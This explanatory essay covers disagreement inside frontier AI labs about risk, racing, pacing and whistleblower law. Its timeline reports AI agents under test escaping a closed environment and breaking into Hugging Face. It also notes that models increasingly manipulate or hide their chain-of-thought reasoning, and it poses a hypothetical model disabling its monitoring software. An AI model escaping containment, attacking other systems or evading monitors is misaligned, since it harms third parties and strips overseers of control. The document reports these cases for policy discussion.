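# Hope and worry inside AI labs, and what their public statements show

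## What people in AI labs disagree about

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm; and Meta, which owns Facebook. Many people who work there expect to help build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. They hope these systems will cure diseases and make the world far richer, but many also think the same systems could kill everyone or leave people with no say over their own future. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a public statement in 2023 that acknowledged a "risk of extinction from AI", as NPR recalled two years later.

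Lab staff fall roughly into four groups. Executives set strategy, raise money and deal with governments. Capabilities researchers make the models more capable, for instance by running pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Safety researchers test models for dangerous behaviour and work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and act on good values. Product and policy staff sell the models, support customers and put the company's case to lawmakers.

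Worry extends well beyond the safety teams. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, signed an open letter about slowing AI development in July 2026 and commented that a rapid acceleration in capabilities "might be dangerous for society". Recruiters and salespeople signed too. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), reproduces the signature page and the 70 comments signers left there. The comments cover a wide range of opinion, but they are skewed by a selection effect, because everyone who wrote one had already agreed to sign and the people who commented differ from those who didn't.

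One of the signers, Stephanie Chan of Google, wrote that she was signing "in a personal capacity", a phrase employees use to show that they aren't speaking for their employer. Companies sometimes take the same position as their employees. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

### How hope and worry fit together

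Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance to catastrophe, a 60% chance to a very good outcome, and the other 30% to futures in between. At a recruiting event, the researcher can say that a very good future is six times as likely as a catastrophe. Before a parliamentary committee, the same researcher can warn of a one-in-ten chance of the worst disaster in history. Both statements fit these estimates, but a newspaper that prints only one will make the researcher sound like either an optimist or a doomsayer.

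Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, takes a similar position in a comment that akrolsmir copied. Kratzer wrote, "I think the most likely outcomes are good," but added that the risk of bad and even catastrophic ones was high enough to take seriously.

People's feelings about AI, their estimates of its risks and their views on what should be done are best considered separately. A risk estimate, often called p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at greater than 10%, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Hubinger specified an outcome and a period. Many people specify neither, so two people who both say 10% may mean different things. One may mean extinction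 by 2036 and the other any permanent loss of human control, at any date.

People's feelings match these numbers only loosely. One anonymous Google employee in akrolsmir's copy allowed that the risk might be "very low" but still wrote about children being wiped out. By contrast, an interviewee on NPR smiled through a conversation about the danger and said there was nothing anyone could do about it. The same person can also feel both excitement and dread. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* describes an Anthropic employee who spends the day "often mesmerized, even spooked" by new models, and the evening discussing how AI could cure cancer or destroy humankind. The description isn't tied to a named person, so it is a journalist's impression of a typical employee.

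Whether people want to continue, slow down or stop also depends on what they think each course would do to the risk. Two researchers could both put the risk at 10% and still disagree. One might want a treaty because she believes that a slowdown by every lab would reduce the risk to 5%. The other might want to carry on because he believes that careful labs would comply while careless ones pulled ahead, so the attempt would raise the risk to 12%. People with very different estimates can also support the same policy. Jeremy Hadfield and Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who both work at Anthropic, signed the July letter. Hadfield does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet, while Edwards-Appell called building machines smarter than humans, with nobody knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal".

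In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expresses "deep hope and appreciation" for what AI could do for science, medicine and everyday happiness, but also warns that the moment calls for "extreme caution". Pachocki gives no probability of disaster, but hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace and wants governments to coordinate on the rest. Others are undecided. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, posted the same month about asking, for the first time, whether things were moving too fast, and added "I'm honestly not sure".

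### The questions in dispute

Staff who speak publicly about timing now mostly differ by a few years. An anonymous Anthropic employee, in text copied by akrolsmir, wrote that people inside the companies debate whether AI will be advancing itself past human control "in two years or four". Michael Tontchev, who works on safety evaluations at Meta, expects superhuman AI in three to ten years. The short forecasts rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors. Pachocki strongly expects that progress could continue at its present speed into that stage. Joseph sees the models taking over more of Anthropic's research work every month, but does not know "if or where it tops out". That uncertainty is probably the main reason some forecasts are longer than others.

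Some people in the industry think the whole discussion about the likelihood of disaster is mistaken. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) describes the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and regard stories of murderous machines as science fiction. They point out that people are already dying, and that tens of millions have cancer, many millions have Alzheimer's disease, and 700 million live in poverty. If advanced AI could relieve much of this, every year of delay would harm people it could have helped. Many accelerationists also suspect that safety rules serve the big labs, which can afford compliance departments when start-ups cannot. Some even dispute the value placed on human survival. One of their manifestos argued that humans would never have appeared if earlier species had feared branching into new ones.

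Suppose that each year of delay in AI would mean ten million deaths that AI could have prevented. With about eight billion people alive, that equals the expected deaths from an extra 0.125% chance of everyone dying. Anyone who believes that a year of extra safety work would lower that chance by more than 0.125 percentage points should accept the delay, even counting only people alive today. An accelerationist therefore has to believe that the risk is tiny, or that waiting would do almost nothing to reduce it.

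Most of the accelerationists Vox names are outside the labs. Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan are investors in OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, whose views Vox calls broadly accelerationist, is Meta's former chief AI scientist. Vox also places OpenAI, Google and Meta closer to this camp than Anthropic is, and in its view OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has shown sympathy for it. But in July 2026 Altman told reporters he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI as models grow more capable, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who share the accelerationist view have little reason to sign letters of warning, and it is hard to judge from public sources how many there are.

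People who take the danger seriously disagree about whether alignment is tractable. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether a system tries to do the task it is given, and value alignment is whether it keeps to principles such as honesty when instructions are unclear or the setting is strange. The difficulty is generalisation, since a model trained in some situations must also act well in others that nobody foresaw.

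Labs use two main kinds of training for this. In the first, a grader, usually another AI, checks the model's actions against written principles, and the training process rewards those that conform. Pachocki finds this very effective in the average case but brittle in situations the training didn't cover. In the second, developers steer the model towards the well-behaved part of what it absorbed from human writing. Later training on very hard objectives can undo the effect, because the model learns to adapt its good-sounding thoughts to whatever achieves the goal. To check the results of either kind, OpenAI relies heavily on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less and less, because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

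Specialists draw different conclusions from this situation. Zachary Kenton, who leads an oversight team at Google, wrote in a comment copied by akrolsmir that "oversight is a tractable problem", given more research and time. Hubinger believes that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Madison Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some inside the two companies and some outside. Some insiders believe researchers can solve the control problem, while others say the companies should stop training new models altogether.

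Even people who want pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without necessarily stopping, disagree about it. The basic obstacle is a prisoner's dilemma. Every lab might prefer all of them slowing down to all of them racing, yet each does better by racing, whatever the others do. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same logic to countries, saying that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' account of the labs' appeals. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks that American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that the arms race with China is the real threat, whereas Michael Thiessen of Google points out that China has signalled a wish to cooperate on safety.

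Several signers in akrolsmir's copy doubt that a slowdown would be safe in itself. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a badly prepared attempt could do more harm than good, and signed so that somebody would prepare a better one. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller lab, objects that many proposals would put control of AI into a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI fears that rules covering only public models would push the strongest systems out of public view. The meaning of "slow" also varies. Grace Atwood of Anthropic uses it to mean moving more effort into safety research without slowing research and development. Pachocki, though cautious, sees one strong argument for training smarter models quickly, which is that defenders will need them against dangerous AI built by others.

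An older disagreement is about how much weight to give present harms and jobs. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told critics that society could manage several risks at once, including bias and misinformation, and that ignoring present harms would be reckless, TIME reported. Some lab staff emphasize these issues. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment as reasons for binding regulation, and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta began a list of risks with discrimination and privacy. They are exceptions among the 70 comments in akrolsmir's copy, only a handful of which mention discrimination, jobs or economic shocks. This is partly because the letter was about automating AI research. One anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the most advanced hacking abilities of new models, and worried about moderately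 capable models attacking poorly defended hospitals.

### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

- December 2015: Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. Google had bought DeepMind the year before.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- March 2023: Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others called for a six-month moratorium on the next generation of AI systems. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail, according to Fortune (2023).
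- May 2023: Altman and other lab leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on extinction. TIME noticed that nobody from Meta had.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days.
- May 2024: The two leaders of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence resigned. Journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, contracts in which a person promises not to criticise a company.
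- June 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories.
- February 2026: Anthropic dropped its binding pledge to stop training stronger models once their capabilities outpaced its ability to understand and control them, as Vox recounts.
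- June 2026: Anthropic published research arguing that its models already wrote most of the new code in its own codebase. US export controls forced it to suspend two new models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
- July 2026: AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, as told in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The incident alarmed lab staff because the agents had gone beyond their task and harmed a real company, against the spirit of what Pachocki says their training had taught them. It also unsettled people that Hugging Face had contained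 the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.
- 28 July 2026: Employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*.
- September 2026: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki's essay appeared three days later, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days after that, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives.
- November 2026: Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Anthropic had by then become a publicly traded company.

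## The argument for building a technology one fears

Lab staff who fear AI and build it anyway tend to give some version of one argument. Its premises are:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not any particular lab takes part.
2. The size of the danger depends on how developers build it, so a careful developer at the front makes everyone safer.
3. Useful safety research needs access to the most capable models.
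4. Governments and rival companies listen to a leading lab more than to one that has fallen behind.

If all four claims are true, a careful lab should keep building, and a worried researcher may do more good inside it than outside. Anthropic has called its position a "calculated bet" along these lines, in a passage that the forum user kouteiheika quoted to mock it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how a careful lab might improve the others. Recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. Amodei calls this a race to the top. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic.

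The claim about access goes back to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company expected some of the worst problems to appear only in systems near human level, and said that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will have to come from studying them. These are reasons for researchers to have access to the best models, but not necessarily to own a lab that trains them. Amodei now wants every frontier lab to give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have. If that works, a researcher could study the best models without helping a company compete.

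Amodei admits that a leading lab also speeds up the whole field, and that a lab can still set an example without leading, though with less influence. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could pursue its race to the top from second place.

Someone can defend joining an AI company without defending the company itself. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He thinks the company does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks that a safety researcher can do good inside a harmful company. That defence is weaker for a pretraining researcher, whose daily work makes the models more capable.

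### Benefits forgone

A separate argument, which the accelerationists share, starts from what people lose while they wait for the technology. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) quantifies the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

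In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence that cured ageing would hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years of life, (1 − *x*) × 60 would have to be greater than 40, so *x* would have to be below about 33%.

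Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time, since launching now and never launching are not the only options. In most of the cases he models, the best delay is no more than a few years. The delay is short both when safety work goes very fast, because the risk soon falls, and when it goes very slowly, because waiting gains little.

Even on this accounting, a delay can be worthwhile. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, while the previous section assumed ten million a year. If a successful launch would have prevented all of them and the risk at launch is 10%, a year's delay must cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to be justified, up from 0.125. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, so by his estimate a delay of that length would probably be justified.

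In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who gives those people weight should accept far less risk. Discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he would not call this narrow standpoint the correct one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's and Amodei's recent papers "abhorrent".

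The claim that somebody will build powerful AI anyway also weakens the argument from benefits. If that is true, somebody will deliver the cures too. An extra lab can take credit only for delivering them weeks or months sooner, which gives safety researchers that much less time.

### A worked example

Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if a careful lab leads and 15% if a careless one does. Suppose also that one careful lab's participation adds 2 percentage points to the chance that a careful lab leads. Its participation then lowers the overall risk by 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 percentage points. If a disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, that equals eight million fewer expected deaths, which helps explain why people who accept the argument feel strongly about it.

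If the lab's presence also makes its rivals hurry, and this adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, participation raises the overall risk by 0.1 points, or eight million expected deaths. The table shows, in percentage points, how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Extra risk if a careless lab leads | Shift in who leads | Risk removed | Risk added by a faster race | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
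| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | +0.18 |

Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Measuring the first would mean comparing worlds led by careful labs with worlds led by careless ones. Carlsmith imagines this comparison and says he feels worse about the world without Anthropic. There is some historical evidence about acceleration, but it is mixed. Anthropic says it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back from the public until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. But its founding team had earlier led the training of GPT-3, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, at OpenAI.

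The example also leaves out a lab's influence over policy, which could matter more than everything in the table. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, gives illustrative figures in *How to pace the US frontier*: a 75% chance of AI takeover if companies develop AI at full speed, and about 40% if the government holds them to strict risk limits. On those figures, a lab that made the limits one percentage point more likely would reduce the risk by 0.35 percentage points, and a lab whose lobbying made them one point less likely would increase it by the same amount.

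### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

In the labs' prisoner's dilemma, each of two labs chooses whether to slow down or race. The payoff table below ranks the outcomes for each lab from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Lab A's number first in each pair.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Lab A does better by racing in either column, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. The same holds for Lab B, so both race and each get 2 when they could each have had 3.

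The rankings are open to doubt, because a lab that really expected a reckless win to kill its own staff might rank racing alone below slowing together. If the 3s and 4s in the table were swapped, each lab would slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each lab would need only proof of what the other was doing, since neither would gain by cheating.

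The real race also differs from the table because labs choose again with every new model. A lab can slow down for a month, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't. This works less well if labs expect a final round, as they may if they think recursive self-improvement will give someone a permanent lead.

Labs can also talk to each other. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal for pacing. But talk alone doesn't change the rewards for racing, and Amodei says that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. A government could change the rewards by fining labs that race. A fine that cut the payoff for racing from 4 to below 3 when the other lab slows, and from 2 to below 1 when it races, would make slowing the better choice in both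 cases. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose pacing on American companies today with little setup.

Labs could also slow down without stopping completely. One option from the AI Futures Project would require companies to spend 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on published safety research. Another would let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The group expects an American slowdown to slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal from. The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that Chinese labs might accept a partial slowdown because they would give up little. It compares this to the SALT arms talks, in which the Soviet Union negotiated while slightly behind in delivery systems.

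### Objections and replies

Every lab can believe it is the careful one. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google with the technology, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its leadership. Both times, this created another competitor. Matuschak, in reading notes titled *Anthropic*, complains that the company's 2023 statement never discusses the incentives of its founders, funders or employees, all of which push towards acceleration. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee wrote that holding shares in the company was a tiny source of bias compared with friends and status. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith planned to accept shares for the time being, and acknowledged the conflict of interest.

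Bias doesn't make a belief false, and some labs surely are more careful than others. But staff who know they are biased should probably assume that the difference is smaller than it looks to them. In the example above, cutting the difference from 5 points to 1 makes participation harmful even if the faster race adds only 0.03 points.

Critics also say that safety work can speed up capabilities. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. RLHF makes models better behaved and also much easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledges that people in AI safety dispute whether it was "really" safety research. The company says that it was, because later alignment methods built on it and because more honest models can help with alignment research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with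 capabilities, so it would require labs to publish the results. A lab gains little from a discovery that all its rivals can use. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that spreading even pure safety techniques may not always lower the risk, because selfish developers who value their own survival may take bigger risks than humanity should. For example, a technique that halves the danger of a launch could persuade a developer to launch years earlier.

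The claim that "it is happening anyway" may be true only because so many people act on it. Each lab points to the others as proof that the race will go on, while its own work gives them the same reason to continue. Karpf writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation shapes what companies find profitable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (January 2026) called belief in inevitable doom "false and self-fulfilling", yet described the arrival of powerful AI as inevitable. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, rejected the argument that a competitor will move faster if one's own lab stops, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

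The reply is that a belief can be self-fulfilling for an industry and still be true for each company in it. If one lab closed, the others would hire its staff, so the case for stopping depends on whether it would persuade anyone else to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made this point in an interview quoted under Carlsmith's essay. Speaking only for himself, he said clear signs of malice in a very powerful AI would make him stop. If the signs were ambiguous, he said, he would ask whether a public halt would lead to regulation or only to laughter.

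The hardest objection to answer is that the eight billion people who would bear the risk from superintelligence haven't consented to it, as a patient consents to surgery. Defenders can reply that people haven't consented to the deaths that delay would cause either, and that if one lab withdrew, its rivals would still put people at risk. These replies show at most that the choice is forced on everyone, not that a company has the right to make it. Carlsmith, who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, believes that "no private company should be in a position to impose" such a risk. He joined an AI company anyway, while supporting efforts to prevent any private company from having that power.

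### Saunders's principles for the race

William Saunders worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams and then resigned. In 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, an AI safety bill, Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, proposed rules for people in his former position. He starts from the Manhattan Project. He can imagine joining it to stop Hitler, but hopes that he would have left once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Alex Zhao of OpenAI has made the same comparison, warning that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, as Axios reported. Saunders's eight principles are, in brief:

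1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority you can for risky decisions.
2. Impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. When racing, have an exit strategy.
4. Keep accurate intelligence about the race.
5. Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try alternatives to racing.
7. Give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
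8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

He defines a lab as racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad for other people and justifies it by saying the world is better off if the lab wins. A lab can be racing even if its rivals don't react. An exit strategy means writing down in advance what would make the lab stop, such as a comfortable lead. After stopping, the company could stay open and work on making its existing models more reliable.

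Saunders wants independent reviewers to check the evidence of benefit. He thinks benefits of 1.1 times the harms would not be enough, because the estimates may be wrong, but ten times might be. The tenfold standard is a demanding test for the argument from participation. In the example above, a careful lab removes 0.1 points of risk, so its presence could add no more than 0.01 points by speeding up the race, and no lab can show that. Saunders says he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting, because some failures are permanent. Bostrom would object that the people who die while everyone waits are a permanent loss too.

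Saunders judged his two main examples by these rules. In its first draft of a safety framework, OpenAI didn't say whether it would release a system it had rated a "Critical" danger. Saunders and several colleagues urged the company to commit to not releasing one. OpenAI did so, but its chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. Saunders faulted Anthropic for persuading California's lawmakers to drop a proposed state body on frontier models from SB 1047 instead of helping to design a better one.

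### The case for an early pause

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), published the day after Amodei's November essay. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard for an international slowdown. American labs would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then proceed as slowly as they could without losing.

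The two sides disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a large difference. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the group's preferred course, in which superintelligence is delayed until 2040 and all AI research is public.

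Lifland welcomes Amodei's smaller measures but estimates that they would gain little time. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. In the group's model, this delays the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days and would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Postponing one large training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

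Others think an early pause would be wasted. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that it would freeze progress when safety work achieves least, and prefers limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more. Amodei similarly says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but he considers today's models extremely valuable for alignment research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, warns that slowing down means giving up real benefits, but supports preparing the means to do it.

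## What employees may say, and what speaking costs them

People who join a frontier lab usually sign contracts that limit what they can say about it. A confidentiality agreement bars employees from disclosing facts such as test results and plans for unreleased models, while a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing the lab, even if they reveal no secrets. An employee under a confidentiality agreement can usually tell a journalist that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but can't describe the experiment that led to the estimate. This probably helps explain why lab staff publish many opinions about risk but little of the evidence behind them.

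### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Those who didn't sign fairly quickly risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) describes this threat as unusual even in Silicon Valley.

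Signing was risky too. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, signers took on unlimited liability for any financial or reputational harm they later caused the company, so a critical blog post could in principle have ruined its author. The secrecy clause also made silence hard to interpret, because outsiders couldn't tell which of the hundreds of former OpenAI staff working elsewhere in the technology industry had no complaints and which had signed.

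*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. His refusal was a costly signal, an act that is more believable because an insincere person would be unlikely to accept the loss. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage and said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which Futurism thought seemed to contradict Kokotajlo's account of giving his up. Even if OpenAI never cancelled any equity, the threat could still have silenced people.

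Sam Altman apologised, saying he hadn't known about the provision and should have. Vox then published leaked documents signed by Altman and other executives. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the signatures as a sign that he did know. They show he approved the documents, though he may not have read every clause. Windows Central quotes a memo in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier. OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from theirs, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

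Anthropic had put similar clauses into some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company was removing them and wouldn't enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. Google DeepMind and Meta have said less publicly about their terms.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, and six signed anonymously. The anonymous signers included all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

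The signers argued that AI companies know far more about the risks than they have to tell anyone. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking to anyone except the companies themselves, and ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried the signers weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to:

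1. stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risk, and not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
2. set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
3. support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

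Companies have gone furthest on the first request. OpenAI had already announced its changes before the letter appeared, and Anthropic announced its own the following month. California now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel, which meets part of the second request, but it doesn't require them to connect the channel to an independent organisation. Progress on the third is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the open letter that their employees signed in July 2026, but that letter was about the pace of the whole industry and didn't single out either company. The fourth request remains largely unmet. California's AI law protects employees who report to officials or to people inside the company, but not those who give confidential information to a newspaper.

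### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, stops AI developers from punishing whistleblowers for certain disclosures. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, the only companies publicly known to have done so were OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

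Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 to the authorities, such as a large developer making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or breaking its own published safety framework. Staff can therefore challenge what their company tells the public, but they have to do so by telling officials. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI thinks this definition could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only part of the safety team, and a court may have to decide which.

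The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths seems to fall short. So does a risk of hundreds of deaths at different times and through separate channels. A cyberattack that a human directs doesn't meet the second of these conditions, however large it is.

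The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how high this threshold is. AI agents carried out a cyberattack, which is one of the listed types of danger, but an employee who foresaw it would still have needed reason to expect a billion dollars of damage or dozens of casualties. Sayidali and colleagues use the same incident to argue that it is unclear whether American law more broadly would have protected someone who warned the government.

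An opinion about the long-term future is even less likely to qualify. If an OpenAI safety researcher posts online that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036, SB 53 gives no protection, because it doesn't cover disclosures to the public. If the researcher sends the same sentence to California's attorney general, it still doesn't identify anything OpenAI is doing that creates a specific danger. A report that an unreleased model has twice disabled its monitoring software, and that managers plan to give it access to the internet anyway, would be much more likely to qualify. The law protects people who bring evidence about their own company, whereas much of the public debate is about forecasts for the whole industry.

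For protected reports, the rules on retaliation are fairly strong. Under the text published by FindLaw, once an employee has shown that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must also send monthly updates to people who use its anonymous channel and share their reports with its directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press notes that directors don't receive reports that accuse them. Employees can use the channel in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for their belief. Someone who reports a sincere but weakly supported suspicion could lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section.

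California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, while the law defines large developers as those with annual revenue starting at $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more than the fine. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that lawmakers also narrowed the protections late in the process. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the amendments. Labs often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, so this change excluded some of the people best placed to find a problem.

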